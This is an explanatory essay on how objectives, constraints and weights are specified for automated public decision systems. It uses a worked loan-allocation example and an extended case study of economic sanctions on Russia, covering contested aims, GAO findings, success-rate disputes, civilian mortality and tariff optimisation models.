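# Specifying objectives for automated public decision systems

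## What a decision system has to be told

An automated public decision system is software that makes, ranks or recommends decisions for a public body. Some of these systems only add up points from a form that a caseworker fills in, and the people with the highest totals move to the front of the queue. Others are statistical models trained on years of records, and a few are language models, programs that produce text in reply to written instructions. For all of them, somebody must state the purpose in advance, in a form that a computer can work with. Legislators and ministers rarely write goals in precise mathematical terms, but *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023), which reviews two checklists for governments that buy AI, concludes that every AI system requires goals in that form.

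Public decision systems screen benefit claims, select contracts for audit, score defendants for bail, and rank patients for donated organs and homeless people for housing. They can also help analysts compare economic sanctions. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that governments in 35 of 36 countries surveyed use AI, though that count includes chatbots and drafting aids. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, of which 1,818 had reached at least a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that the agencies marked 445 as "high-impact", meaning the AI is the principal basis for an outcome. Brazil's audit system, Alice, checked nearly 191,000 public purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits.

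### Variables, objective, constraints

In a commentary for the Brookings Institution, *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, asked whether government help for businesses hit by the pandemic should go to the firms with the most employees or to those most likely to repay. Software that hands out the loans can't run until someone answers this question. Officials can write the criteria for an emergency loan scheme without answering it, and Coyle thinks political compromise often depends on their not answering.

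Suppose the scheme has money for one loan and two firms apply for the same amount. Firm A would save 40 jobs and has a 0.5 chance of repaying the loan. Firm B would save 10 jobs and has a 0.9 chance of repaying it. These numbers are invented.

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, a university course on the subject, write every problem of this kind in one form:

minimise f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0, for i = 1, …, m

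Here x is the decision variable, which is what the system chooses. The objective function f₀ gives each possible choice a score. The functions fᵢ express the constraints, which every permitted choice must meet whatever its score. Maximising f₀ is the same as minimising −f₀.

For the loan, let x_A equal 1 if firm A gets the money and 0 if it does not, and define x_B the same way for firm B. The budget covers only one loan, so x_A + x_B ≤ 1. "Save jobs" becomes the objective 40x_A + 10x_B, which is largest when A gets the loan. With the same firms, data and budget, "maximise repayment" becomes 0.5x_A + 0.9x_B, which is largest when B gets it.

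*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) argues that value judgments enter the rest of the specification as well as the objective, and the loan example supports this. The decision variable, x, assumes that somebody has the authority to choose between A and B, and that the choice is all or nothing. Nobody can split the loan, offer a grant or go back to the treasury for more, because x cannot represent those options. The budget constraint also reflects a choice, made by a legislature. Officials can also use a constraint to protect an aim. If the rules bar any firm with less than a 0.6 chance of repayment, A is excluded, and a system with the objective "save jobs" lends to B, which would save fewer jobs.

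Whether a choice is optimal therefore depends on the formula, and A is optimal for one formula and B for the other. Laufer and colleagues point out that swapping "minimise" for "maximise" makes the worst choice optimal, and that any decision is the solution to some optimisation problem, given a narrow enough set of options and a suitable objective. If an agency announces that it has found the optimal recipient, the public can't know what the recipient is optimal for until the agency publishes the formula.

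### Prediction and decision

In a real scheme, the 0.5 and the 0.9 would come from a predictive model, and in many public systems the software produces only such predictions. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things that people often confuse. The prediction is a number, R(X) = E[Y | X], the expected value of an outcome Y for a person with recorded characteristics X. The assessment sorts people into categories, usually with a cut-off, such as "high risk" if R(X) > t. The decision is what the judge, nurse or caseworker then does, and the outcome is what happens to the person afterwards.

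In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors, such as age and type of offence, giving one point for each factor in a man's favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, as did 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. These scores can help a parole board estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending, but the board still has to decide how much reoffending to accept in return for releasing more men.

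The loan agency has the same problem, and a little algebra shows what is missing. Say the agency counts a repaid loan as a gain of g and a default as a loss of l. With a chance p of repayment, lending beats refusing when pg > (1 − p)l, which rearranges to

p > l / (g + l)

If a default is three times as bad as a repaid loan is good, the cut-off is 0.75, so B qualifies and A does not. If a default is only half as bad, the cut-off is one third and both qualify. The predictive model is the same in both cases. Making it more accurate would improve the estimates of 0.5 and 0.9 but would not change the ratio of l to g, because that ratio is a judgement about what defaults and rescued firms are worth.

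The cut-offs that decision systems use do not always have a stated derivation. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note that a cut-off can come from a budget or from the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error. The Public Safety Assessment scores defendants awaiting trial in the United States, and a widely circulated table converts its scores into recommended conditions of release. Liu and colleagues report that it is unclear how the table's thresholds were chosen. Over 60% of Americans live in places that use some pretrial risk tool. Courts use the predicted chance that a defendant will fail to appear to decide on both detention and supervised release, which can mean an ankle monitor or help from a social worker. The prediction alone does not determine which of these should follow a high score.

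Sometimes a prediction is enough. Raji and colleagues give the example of an umbrella. We already know that it keeps the rain off, so the only open question is whether it will rain. Loans are harder because the effect of the action is also uncertain. "Would save 40 jobs" is a claim about a difference, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], where Y(1) is the number of jobs if the firm gets the loan and Y(0) the number if it does not. A loan to a firm with 200 employees that would have survived anyway saves no jobs. A list of firms ranked by their danger of collapse can therefore differ greatly from a list ranked by the jobs a loan would save, since some of the firms in most danger will fail with or without the money. Raji and colleagues do not say that one list is always right. There is a case for helping whoever is worst off and a case for helping whoever gains most. They want agencies to debate this choice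 openly, because at present it is often built into software that someone else designed.

### Why the task looks easy

On paper, none of this is much trouble. Textbook decision theory starts with a utility function u, which gives a number to every combination of action and result. The best action a is the one with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(y | a) · u(a, y),

where the sum runs over the possible results y. The exercises at the end of the chapter supply u. Boyd and Vandenberghe sum up the attraction of their own field as "say what you want, not how to get it", and for the large class of problems they call convex, the solving is reliable and fast enough to help land rockets.

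Recht gives the clearest account of how much follows once the measure of success is in place. Take a population in which each person has recorded characteristics x and an outcome y of 0 or 1. Fix a scoring rule S(p, y) that says how bad it is to have predicted p when y happened, and agree to judge every forecaster by the average score. Anyone working from the records alone must treat people with identical records identically. So group them, and let q be the share of a group for whom y = 1. The group's average score is then

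q · S(p, 1) + (1 − q) · S(p, 0),

and the best p is whatever makes this smallest. With squared error, S(p, y) = (p − y)², setting the derivative to zero gives p = q: the best forecast is the group's past rate, provided the future resembles the past. Recht calls this metrical determinism, because the metric fixes the best action and leaves nothing over for insight to add. He thinks it explains a finding that has annoyed clinicians for seventy years. In one review of 136 comparisons between statistical rules and expert judgement, the rules were clearly better in 46% and the experts in under 6%.

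S is an input to that derivation, like u in the textbook, and nobody has to justify it. A person who supplies a bad S gets an excellent solution to the wrong problem. Shen and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that may sit at a busy junction for ever because its designers encoded "drive safely" as "always give way". That mistake is easy to spot because everybody knows roughly what safe driving looks like. Public bodies are often in a harder position. Shen and colleagues observe that the objective sometimes remains unclear even at the policy level, and then the engineer has no clear objective to encode.

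### Weighting both equally

Coyle mentions a third possible objective for the loan scheme, which is to weight jobs and repayment equally. It is the only one of the three that does not yet determine which firm to choose, although it sounds like the moderate option.

Boyd and Vandenberghe define one option as dominating another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The options that nothing dominates make up the efficient frontier, where doing better on one aim means doing worse on another. A and B are both on it. If a third firm offered 10 jobs and a 0.1 chance of repayment, the agency could reject it without weighing jobs against money, because B offers as many jobs and a better chance of repayment. To choose between A and B, the agency has to weigh jobs against money, because neither firm dominates the other.

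The usual way to choose is to set a weight, which acts as an exchange rate between jobs and the chance of repayment. If v is the value of one saved job, measured in chance of repayment, each firm's score is v × jobs + chance. A gets 40v + 0.5 and B gets 10v + 0.9. A wins if 30v is more than 0.4, which means one job is worth more than about 1.33 percentage points of repayment chance, and B wins if a job is worth less than that.

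A weighted sum with positive weights always selects an option on the frontier, but when the choices are whole firms, it cannot select every option there. Suppose a firm C would save 20 jobs and has a 0.7 chance of repayment. No other option dominates it, and many people would consider it a sensible compromise. But C beats B only if v is above 0.02, and beats A only if v is below 0.01. No value of v meets both conditions, so a system that uses a weighted sum will never lend to C.

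Jobs and probabilities come in different units, so an instruction to weight them equally has no definite meaning until someone puts them on a common scale. This step is known as normalisation. One natural method is to divide jobs by 40, the most that either applicant offers. Another is to divide by 200, if that is the size of the largest firm the scheme admits. Both are reasonable, but they lead to different firms getting the money.

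| Objective | Firm A | Firm B | Loan goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs only | 40 | 10 | A |
| Chance of repayment only | 0.5 | 0.9 | B |
| Half each, jobs divided by 40 | 0.75 | 0.575 | A |
| Half each, jobs divided by 200 | 0.35 | 0.475 | B |
| Half each, raw jobs, chance as a fraction | 20.25 | 5.45 | A |
| Half each, raw jobs, chance in per cent | 45 | 50 | B |

The last two rows differ only in whether a programmer typed 0.5 or 50. In the two rows above them, dividing by N and then weighting equally is the same as setting v to 1/N, so any divisor under 75 favours A and any over 75 favours B. Equal weights mean nothing until the units are fixed, so whoever chooses the units also sets the exchange rate.

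Letting the applicants set the scale does not solve this, because an applicant that nobody would fund can then determine whether A or B gets the loan. A common method gives the worst applicant on each aim a 0 and the best a 1. If only A and B apply, each scores one 1 and one 0, and they tie. If the hopeless firm with 10 jobs and a 0.1 chance also applies, it extends the repayment scale downwards, A's 0.5 moves from the bottom of the scale to the middle, and A wins by 0.75 to 0.5. If the third applicant is instead a hopeless firm that would save no jobs and has a 0.5 chance, B wins by 0.625 to 0.5.

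The British government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends swing weighting, in which the weight on each criterion has to take account of the gap between the best and worst options on it. For the loan, an official can't usefully answer "How important are jobs, compared with repayment?" but can answer "Would you accept a fall in the chance of repayment from 0.9 to 0.5 in order to save 30 more jobs?" A minister who says yes has chosen firm A and valued each job at 1.33 percentage points of repayment probability or more. A colleague who is just as keen on the scheme may say no.

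## A contested goal: what economic sanctions are for

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government puts on trade or finance with another country, or with particular people and firms there, for reasons of foreign policy. The people who vote for them often have different goals. One senator votes to freeze a foreign bank's assets because she expects the bank's government to back down. Another doesn't expect that, but votes for the freeze to punish the bank's owners for what they have done. The freeze passes, although neither purpose had majority support.

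A goal is contested when supporters of the same policy disagree about what the policy is for, so that one can call a result a success while another calls it a failure. Many goals are vague rather than contested. "Reduce Russia's oil revenue" lacks an amount and a deadline, but people who all want less revenue can agree on both. Other policies have several aims that all their supporters accept. In December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia barred their shippers and insurers from handling Russian crude oil sold above $60 a barrel. This price cap was meant to cut Russia's revenues while keeping world energy markets stable, according to *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency. People who want both still have to decide how much risk of an oil shock to accept for a given cut in revenue,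 which means choosing a weight, like the one between jobs and repayment in the loan scheme.

These cases differ in what supporters would still disagree about if they all had complete information about what happened. People with a vague goal would agree on whether it was met once they clarified its wording. People with several agreed aims would agree on how far each was achieved, though they might still disagree about how to weigh them. People with a contested goal would disagree about which facts matter, and sometimes about whether a given fact is good or bad. Anyone writing an objective function for this last group can't start by choosing weights, because the group hasn't agreed on which quantities to include.

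In *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (1999), the political scientist David Baldwin suggests that scholars of sanctions talk past one another because they ask different questions. He doubts that the subject itself is the cause, and he wants scholars to specify the goal before they measure success. This is good advice for scholars, who can each answer their own question. But a government has to pick one set of measures on behalf of all its supporters, and clearer questions may only reveal how much those supporters disagree.

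### Six aims

The most ambitious aim is to change what the target government does. To measure success, evaluators have to determine how much of the demand the government met and whether it would have made the same concession without sanctions. Brookings' *A Sanctions Guidebook for Policymakers* (2024), by Emily Blanchard, a former chief economist of the State Department, gives South Africa as an easy case because other governments knew they could lift their sanctions once Nelson Mandela was free and apartheid was over.

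A government may instead want to limit what the target can do, whatever the target decides. Blanchard's example is the attempt to slow China's development of technologies with military uses, without expecting Beijing to change its policy. Here one would measure the price, quantity and quality of the goods that still get through or, better, the weapons the target manages to build. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, calls this economic warfare and does not count it as a sanction.

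Deterrence aims to prevent future actions by the target or by anyone else who is watching. It succeeds when an invasion or a bomb test does not happen, so measuring it means comparing events with what would have happened without sanctions, which nobody can observe. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a collection of 174 case studies, say that it is often difficult or impossible to tell whether sanctions deterred anything. One of their examples is the US measures against the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan.

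Sanctions can also signal condemnation. Blanchard cites the US ban on Russian seafood, which officials expected to do little damage but which showed solidarity with other G7 countries. A signal could fairly be judged by how many governments join in and whether the audience comes to believe that the sender means it. Blanchard regards such measures as requiring little sacrifice by definition. Baldwin thinks a signal is credible only if the sender sacrifices something, since anyone can talk without doing so. He thinks the 1980 grain embargo made President Carter's objection to the invasion of Afghanistan more believable than a diplomatic protest would have.

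If Baldwin is right, some damage to the sender's own economy can be useful. *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (2026) estimates that consumer prices in 42 countries that sanctioned Russia were higher in 2022–24 than they would otherwise have been, though it warns that unobserved differences between these countries and the comparison group could account for some of the gap. An official who wants to coerce Russia at the lowest economic cost would count the higher prices as a loss, while one who wants to demonstrate resolve might count part of them as a gain.

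Punishment is another distinct aim. Nossal (1989), in *International Sanctions as International Punishment*, divides the purposes of punishment into compulsion, prevention and retribution. Compulsion and prevention are close to coercion and deterrence, but retribution responds to a past wrong. It succeeds once the wrongdoer has suffered for it, even if the wrongdoer never changes, and is measured by the target's loss.

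Some sanctions are mainly for voters at home. When the League of Nations imposed sanctions on Italy in 1935, the British opposition politician David Lloyd George remarked that they had come too late to save Abyssinia but just in time to save the British government. Opinion polls can measure this kind of success quickly. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge the motive but give no credit for it, since they judge sanctions only by changes in the target's policies, behaviour or regime. A Cato Unbound essay on their scale mentions President Reagan's sanctions after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Informed officials had little hope of changing Soviet policy. The sanctions may well have satisfied public outrage, but that does not count as a foreign policy success.

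### The measures against Russia

To assess whether US sanctions and export controls on Russia were achieving their objectives, GAO's auditors first had to identify those objectives. Officials at the State Department, the Treasury and the Commerce Department referred them to executive orders, statements by G7 leaders, published rules, National Security Council guidance and press releases. The auditors reviewed nearly 300 press releases and fact sheets, split roughly evenly among the three departments, issued between 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, and 17 January 2025. From these and other documents, they drew up their own three broad categories of objectives: damaging Russia's economy, including its revenue; hindering its war effort; and holding to account those who support the war or abuse human rights.

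In their 2022 releases, State and the Treasury wrote of imposing severe costs on the whole Russian economy. By 2023, several releases had narrower objectives, such as reducing revenue from metals and mining. When the auditors asked officials about the objectives, each department gave a different list. State's had five objectives and the Treasury's had two, while Commerce's included cutting off the Russian elite from allied luxury goods. None of these answers appeared in any agency document.

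GAO also interviewed 11 outside specialists, who generally accepted the three categories but disagreed about what they included. Two specialists described different goals for the same campaign of frozen accounts and seized yachts. One said the government had believed that pressure on President Putin and the oligarchs would deter the war effort, which did not happen. The other said that creating friction inside the regime had never been a major goal. In this specialist's view, the campaign was meant to condemn its targets and make their lives more difficult, and the oligarchs had indeed retreated into Russia and faced more public condemnation.

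None of the three departments had set measurable targets. Commerce had analysed how much its controls raised Russia's costs, but it had not said what increase it wanted. The Treasury tracked Russia's tax receipts and oil revenues, but a senior official said its sanctions analysts had no framework for assessing the programmes systematically. GAO suggested possible targets, such as a given percentage fall in Russia's oil revenues or in its imports of products on the Common High Priority List, which covers 50 product categories that Russia seeks for its war effort.

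GAO then estimated the damage to the economy by a method called synthetic control. It took a weighted mix of six countries (Poland, Mexico, Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia, Algeria and Sudan) that resembled Russia on economic indicators for 2017–2021. If g is Russia's growth in a given year, gⱼ is growth in country j and wⱼ is that country's weight in the mix, the estimated effect is

g − Σ wⱼgⱼ

In 2022 Russia's growth was about 6 percentage points below that of the mix. In 2023 and 2024 GAO found no statistically significant difference. The method cannot separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the war, which began at the same time. Growth is also a poor guide to how the Russian economy is doing, because military spending counts towards GDP. That spending rose from 3.6% of GDP in 2021 to an estimated 7.1% in 2024.

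The verdict on all this depends on the aim:

| Aim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Make Russia end the war | Russia was still fighting in September 2025 | Failure |
| Limit its military supplies | World exports to Russia of listed high-priority products fell from $12.2 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022, then rose to $8.2 billion in 2023 | Partial success |
| Deter other invasions | Nobody can observe the invasions that did not happen | Unknown |
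| Signal condemnation | A broad coalition took part, and the US had named over 6,000 people and organisations by January 2025 | Success |
| Punish Russia | Growth was about 6 points lower in 2022, and allied governments immobilised $280 billion of reserves | Success in 2022, less clear since |
| Satisfy voters at home | GAO did not study this | Unknown |

If sanctions caused the whole 6-point shortfall, someone who wanted Russia to suffer could call them a success, but someone who wanted Russia to leave Ukraine would have to see the shortfall as a loss Russia was willing to accept. More precise growth data would not resolve their disagreement.

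The oil price cap had mixed results even on its two agreed aims, keeping markets stable and punishing Russia. Blanchard measures the first by the absence of a spike in the world oil price and the second by the discount at which Russian crude sells compared with Brent, the international benchmark. Russian oil production stayed relatively stable, as the cap's designers intended, though anyone who hoped to shut down Russia's oil trade would call that a failure. The cap's effect on revenue weakened over time. Russia moved its exports to a "shadow fleet" of tankers with hidden owners, and the discount narrowed. The share of Russian crude exports that the cap covered fell from 83% in October 2022, shortly before it took effect, to about 30% in December 2023.

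GAO recommended that all three departments set objectives with measurable targets. Commerce agreed, but warned that focusing too rigidly on particular outcomes could hinder creative approaches. For example, it first restricted electronics, then widened its controls when analysis showed that other goods were reaching the battlefield. The Treasury agreed in principle.

State agreed only in part, accepting that measurable objectives would be useful but denying that it had none. It said it had tried to measure the effects of its work, for example by analysing trade in controlled goods, and that GAO should have considered the strategic plans of State's bureaus and embassies. It also objected to tying objectives to "narrow, fixed, and measurable outcomes", because sanctions are flexible tools of foreign policy. GAO replied that it had read State's strategy for Russia and found no sanctions objectives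 with targets, that two bureau strategies predated the invasion, and that State could change its targets as events changed.

GAO's factual argument is stronger, since State never gave it a document containing a target. The point about flexibility is harder to dismiss, and whether governments benefit from leaving their goals loosely defined is a separate question. GAO lists all seven of the study's recommendations as open.

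### The rouble

Without an agreed measure, politicians tend to use whichever number is moving in the right direction. The rouble plunged in the days after the first sanctions of February 2022, and that March President Biden said in a speech in Poland that the sanctions had reduced it "to rubble". Blanchard explains why this claim made economists uneasy. Russia had surpluses in both its budget and its current account, and its government could stop money leaving the country and make exporters bring their foreign earnings home. It did both, which raised demand for roubles, and the currency was soon trading above its pre-invasion price.

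The rouble's recovery was no better a measure than its fall had been, because the market was by then thin and tightly controlled. A weak rouble was also at most a proxy for economic damage, which was itself a means to something else. Blanchard thinks the early boasts did lasting harm by setting a test that the sanctions then failed, which made it harder to maintain public support for them. Yet she believes the sanctions were succeeding at one of their most important objectives, obstructing Russia's war machine.

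### The 34 per cent

The best-known estimate of how often sanctions work is 34%, and it comes from the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4. One score, r, is for how far the sender got the result it wanted, and the other, c, is for how much the sanctions contributed. An episode is a success if

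r × c ≥ 9

Both scores therefore have to be at least 3. A case in which the sender got everything it wanted (4) with only minor help from sanctions (2) has a product of 8, which counts as a failure. The book covers 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 and counts five of them twice, which gives 41 successes and 79 failures. The success rate is 52% when the aim is to destabilise a government and 20% when it is to weaken an enemy's armed forces.

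Pape re-examined the claimed successes, which number 40 if each case counts once. He credits sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, if the sanctions or the threat of them came before the concession, and if no other explanation is more credible. By these criteria he keeps five successes out of 115 cases, or about 4%. He concludes that force settled 18 of the other claimed successes and that in eight the target made no real concession. He classes six more as trade disputes rather than economic sanctions, and three as indeterminate.

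The two counts differ on Rhodesia. Sanctions began in 1965, white minority rule ended in 1979, and the book counts the case as a success. Pape argues that the sanctions had little effect on the economy for ten years, and that the government sought terms only after guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid. The book also counts the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War as a success. Pape considers the blockade successful economic warfare because it contributed to Germany's military defeat, but he considers it a failed sanction because it produced no popular pressure on the German government to surrender.

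Pape's narrower definition of a sanction explains little of the difference between 34% and 4%. Removing the six trade disputes from both the successes and the total lowers the rate only to 31% (34 of 109). Also counting the 18 cases settled by force as failures lowers it to 15% (16 of 109), so how credit is divided between sanctions and military force matters more than what counts as a sanction. Pape also rechecked only the claimed successes, which could lower the rate but not raise it. He and Elliott continued the argument in *International Security*, where his reply was titled *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

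Baldwin instead objects that both counts leave out most of what a government might want. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. If you buy a bullet and I respond by buying a bulletproof vest, you have not killed me, but you have made me pay for a vest, and if vests are expensive, you have spent your money well. Similarly, a sanction that fails to change a policy can still succeed by making the policy costly. Pape answers that if merely imposing a cost counts as success, no sanction can ever fail, and nobody can test whether sanctions work.

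Pape is right about coercion, and Baldwin is right about punishment and attrition, where the target's loss is part of the aim. Sanctions can still fail under Baldwin's full scheme, because it counts the costs to both sender and target, the effect on the target and what each side has at stake. He adds that a success rate means little without a comparison. A government with no better option can reasonably choose a measure that usually fails. For war, estimates of how often the country that starts it wins range from 40% to 72%, but the studies behind them often define victory loosely and ignore its cost.

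### Harm to civilians

Supporters of sanctions also disagree about how to treat harm to civilians. Many weigh it against whatever the sanctions achieve. Others set a limit on it, and would reject a measure that would kill too many people however well it worked. Some use the harm as a means of coercion. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson recommended boycotts as a "peaceful, silent, deadly remedy" that put a nation under irresistible pressure. Pape lists popular pressure and popular revolt among the ways sanctions are supposed to coerce a government.

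A formula subtracts a cost from the objective and treats a limit as a constraint. A means raises the predicted chance that the target will concede. If a system maximised only that chance, using a model in which hardship produces concessions, it would recommend more hardship.

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) gives the most prominent recent estimate of the harm, using data on 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. After adjusting for income, schooling, war and other factors, it found that death rates under sanctions were about 9% higher for children under five and about 2% higher for people aged 60 to 80. It estimates that unilateral sanctions, which the US or the EU imposes without the United Nations, caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95% confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). Battles killed about 106,000 people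 a year over the same period. Children under five made up 51% of all the deaths the study attributes to sanctions since 1970.

The timing supports a causal reading. Death rates showed no significant difference before sanctions began, and the effect on infants grew the longer sanctions lasted. Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond national resilience*, call the evidence compelling. But the main model includes only whether a country was under a given type of sanction, not how severe the sanction was, and the total comes from applying an average effect to every country concerned. The results for UN sanctions are also puzzling. Rodríguez and colleagues found no statistical evidence that these raise mortality, whereas *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, a review of earlier studies, cites a loss of 1.2 to 1.4 years of life expectancy. The evidence is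 good enough to show that the harm is large, but not to estimate how many people a particular package of sanctions would kill, which is the number a decision system would need.

Suspending aid is a different measure with similar effects. Researchers at Stanford (2025) found that aid sanctions lasting five years or more can cancel out 64% of a poor country's progress in reducing maternal mortality and 26% of its progress in reducing deaths of children under five.

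Rodríguez and colleagues treat the harm from sanctions as a limit on their use. They argue, in a passage quoted in Vračar's *Every year, sanctions kill more people than wars* (2025), that from a rights-based perspective the loss of life is reason enough to call for an end to sanctions. Most governments are not equipped to apply even a looser limit. Pinna Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann report in *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (2023) that governments do not regularly assess the health risks when they impose sanctions. *Sanctions are not a humane alternative to war*, from CISAC, a Stanford research centre on international security, argues that the arrangements for protecting civilians and letting aid through often break down.

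Civilian harm has a poor record as a means of achieving the goals of sanctions. People who want sanctions to stir public anger are not asking for infants to die, but the same fall in imports and public revenue can cause both. Rodríguez and colleagues found that 77% of the deaths linked to sanctions were among people under 15 or between 60 and 80, who are mostly outside the workforce and have little power to bring down a government. Pape argues that nationalism makes people willing to endure a great deal, and that rulers can often shift the burden onto their opponents. He estimates that 2 million people starved under Nigeria's blockade of Biafra in the late 1960s, and finds that their deaths had little effect on the outcome, since Biafra held out until 200,000 Nigerian troops overran its last strongholds.

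## Weights: sanctions written as an optimisation problem

On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Daleep Singh, a White House economic adviser, told reporters that the United States had designed its sanctions for "severe impact on the Russian economy while minimizing the cost to the U.S." and its allies. *A Theory of Economic Sanctions as Terms-of-Trade Manipulation* (Sturm, 2022) quotes the remark to show that officials already think about sanctions in economic terms. A computer could not act on this goal as stated, because beyond some point more damage costs more, and someone has to specify how much cost to accept for a given amount of damage. Economists have since included this trade-off in their models as a weight.

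### The price of a dollar of damage

One such model, from *(Trade) War and Peace* (de Souza, Hu and colleagues, 2023), divides the world into the EU, the US, a group of 11 other sanctioning economies, Russia, and everyone else, and each economy into 23 sectors. Firms make goods from labour and from one another's products, so a tariff on Russian metal raises European carmakers' costs as well as the price of metal. The decision variable is a list of tariffs on Russian goods, one for each sector. For each list, the model calculates wages, prices and trade flows, and from these each country's real income G, which is household income divided by consumer prices.

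Each sanctioning government then chooses its tariffs to maximise

ρ · G(own) − (1 − ρ) · G(Russia)

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1 the government cares only about its own income, and at ρ = 0 it cares only about reducing Russia's. To see what the values in between mean, suppose that raising a tariff a little would cost the EU x dollars and Russia y dollars. The first term falls by ρx and the second adds (1 − ρ)y, so the increase is worthwhile if

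x / y < (1 − ρ) / ρ

The right-hand side is the most the EU will pay to make Russia one dollar poorer. De Souza and colleagues round the values in the table to $0.10, $0.40, $0.70 and $1.50.

| ρ | Most the EU will pay per dollar of Russian loss | Best EU policy in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $0.11 | Tariffs of about 20% on all Russian goods |
| 0.7 | $0.43 | Higher tariffs, still similar across sectors, which cut imports from Russia by 95% |
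| 0.6 | $0.67 | An energy embargo: tariffs above 300% on oil and gas and above 200% on refined petroleum, with tariffs above 50% elsewhere |
| 0.4 | $1.50 | Tariffs above 80% on every sector, in effect an embargo on everything |

Moderate tariffs can nearly end trade because buyers respond strongly to them. To measure this, de Souza and colleagues used anti-dumping cases, in which a government investigates whether foreign firms are selling below their home price. They compared Russian products that received a tariff after an investigation with products that did not. A tariff of 10% cut imports of the product from Russia by about 43%, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. The model instead uses figures for each sector from anti-dumping cases worldwide.

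Even at ρ = 1, the EU puts tariffs on Russia and its own income rises by 0.01%, because it is a large enough customer to push down Russian prices by buying less. Across the whole range of weights, Russia loses between 0.5% and 1.2% of its real income if it does not retaliate, and up to 3% if it does. The sanctioning countries lose at most 0.2%.

De Souza and colleagues describe their findings as robust, and this is true of the general pattern, in which low, uniform tariffs give way to an energy embargo as the weight on damage rises. The price at which this happens is much less stable. When they replaced their estimates of how buyers respond with an earlier published set, an EU embargo on Russian petroleum became the best policy at $0.10 per dollar of damage. An embargo on oil and energy also becomes the best policy at a low price if the rest of the world joins the sanctions. A parliament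 that voted to pay ten cents per dollar of damage could therefore be voting for a 20% tariff or an oil embargo, depending on which estimates its economists used.

### Whose income counts

De Souza and colleagues then changed what counts as damage. In place of Russia's national income they put

Σ wⱼ · Gⱼ

where Gⱼ is the real income of sector j and wⱼ is the share of that sector's sales made by companies belonging to oligarchs, meaning Russians whom the EU, the UK or the US had sanctioned by 10 March 2022. The share is 58% in petroleum, 48% in oil and gas extraction, 9% in services and 5% in agriculture.

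With this objective, a government willing to pay only $0.10 per dollar of damage sets tariffs above 80% on Russian mining and energy, and those imports almost cease. At the same price, the original objective gives tariffs of about 20%. The trade data and the value of ρ are the same in both cases. For energy, changing whose income counts has about the same effect as a sevenfold increase in the price the EU will pay.

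De Souza and colleagues call this quantity the income of oligarchs, but it doesn't measure owners' income, because firms in the model make no profits. A sector's income is its share of Russian jobs multiplied by national real income. Suppose 1% of Russia's workers move from oil and gas extraction to farming and earn the same wage. Nobody is poorer, but the formula gives a loss equal to 0.43% of national income because it multiplies their earnings by 0.05 instead of 0.48.

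In the model, this gives the US and the smaller allies a reason to lower tariffs on Russian goods from sectors with few oligarchs, because lower tariffs there draw workers out of the energy sector. Their total imports from Russia go up, which a minister who had asked for tougher action against oligarchs would probably not expect.

The abstract of the journal version, de Souza, Hu and colleagues (2024), reports the 20% tariff and the $0.70 threshold but omits the oligarch result. Someone who read only the abstract would not learn that the policy depends at least as much on whose damage the formula counts as on how much a government will pay for damage.

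### One formula for every severity

Sturm, a Princeton economist who now publishes as Becko, reaches a more general result with a simpler model. It has two countries, one of which taxes its trade with the other. A large importer can make itself richer with a tariff, since it buys less, the seller's price falls, and it pays less for what it still buys. Economists call this improving its terms of trade. Let t* be the tariff on a good that makes the importer as rich as possible. Sturm proves that the most efficient sanction on that good is

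t = (1 − λ) · t*

where λ is what the importer would pay to make the other country one dollar better off. If λ is 1, the importer values foreign income as much as its own, and the tariff is zero. If λ is 0, it ignores foreign income and sets the self-interested tariff. If λ is negative, it will pay to make the other country poorer. The two models' weights are easy to convert, because λ = −(1 − ρ)/ρ.

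In the simplest case, t* equals the inverse elasticity of supply, the percentage change in the seller's price that goes with a 1% change in the quantity it exports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this is 0.5 for Russian gas and 0.2 for Russian oil.

| λ | Attitude to a dollar of Russian income | Gas tariff | Oil tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worth as much as a dollar at home | 0% | 0% |
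| 0 | Worth nothing | 50% | 20% |
| −0.5 | Would pay 50 cents to remove it | 75% | 30% |
| −1 | Would pay a dollar to remove it | 100% | 40% |

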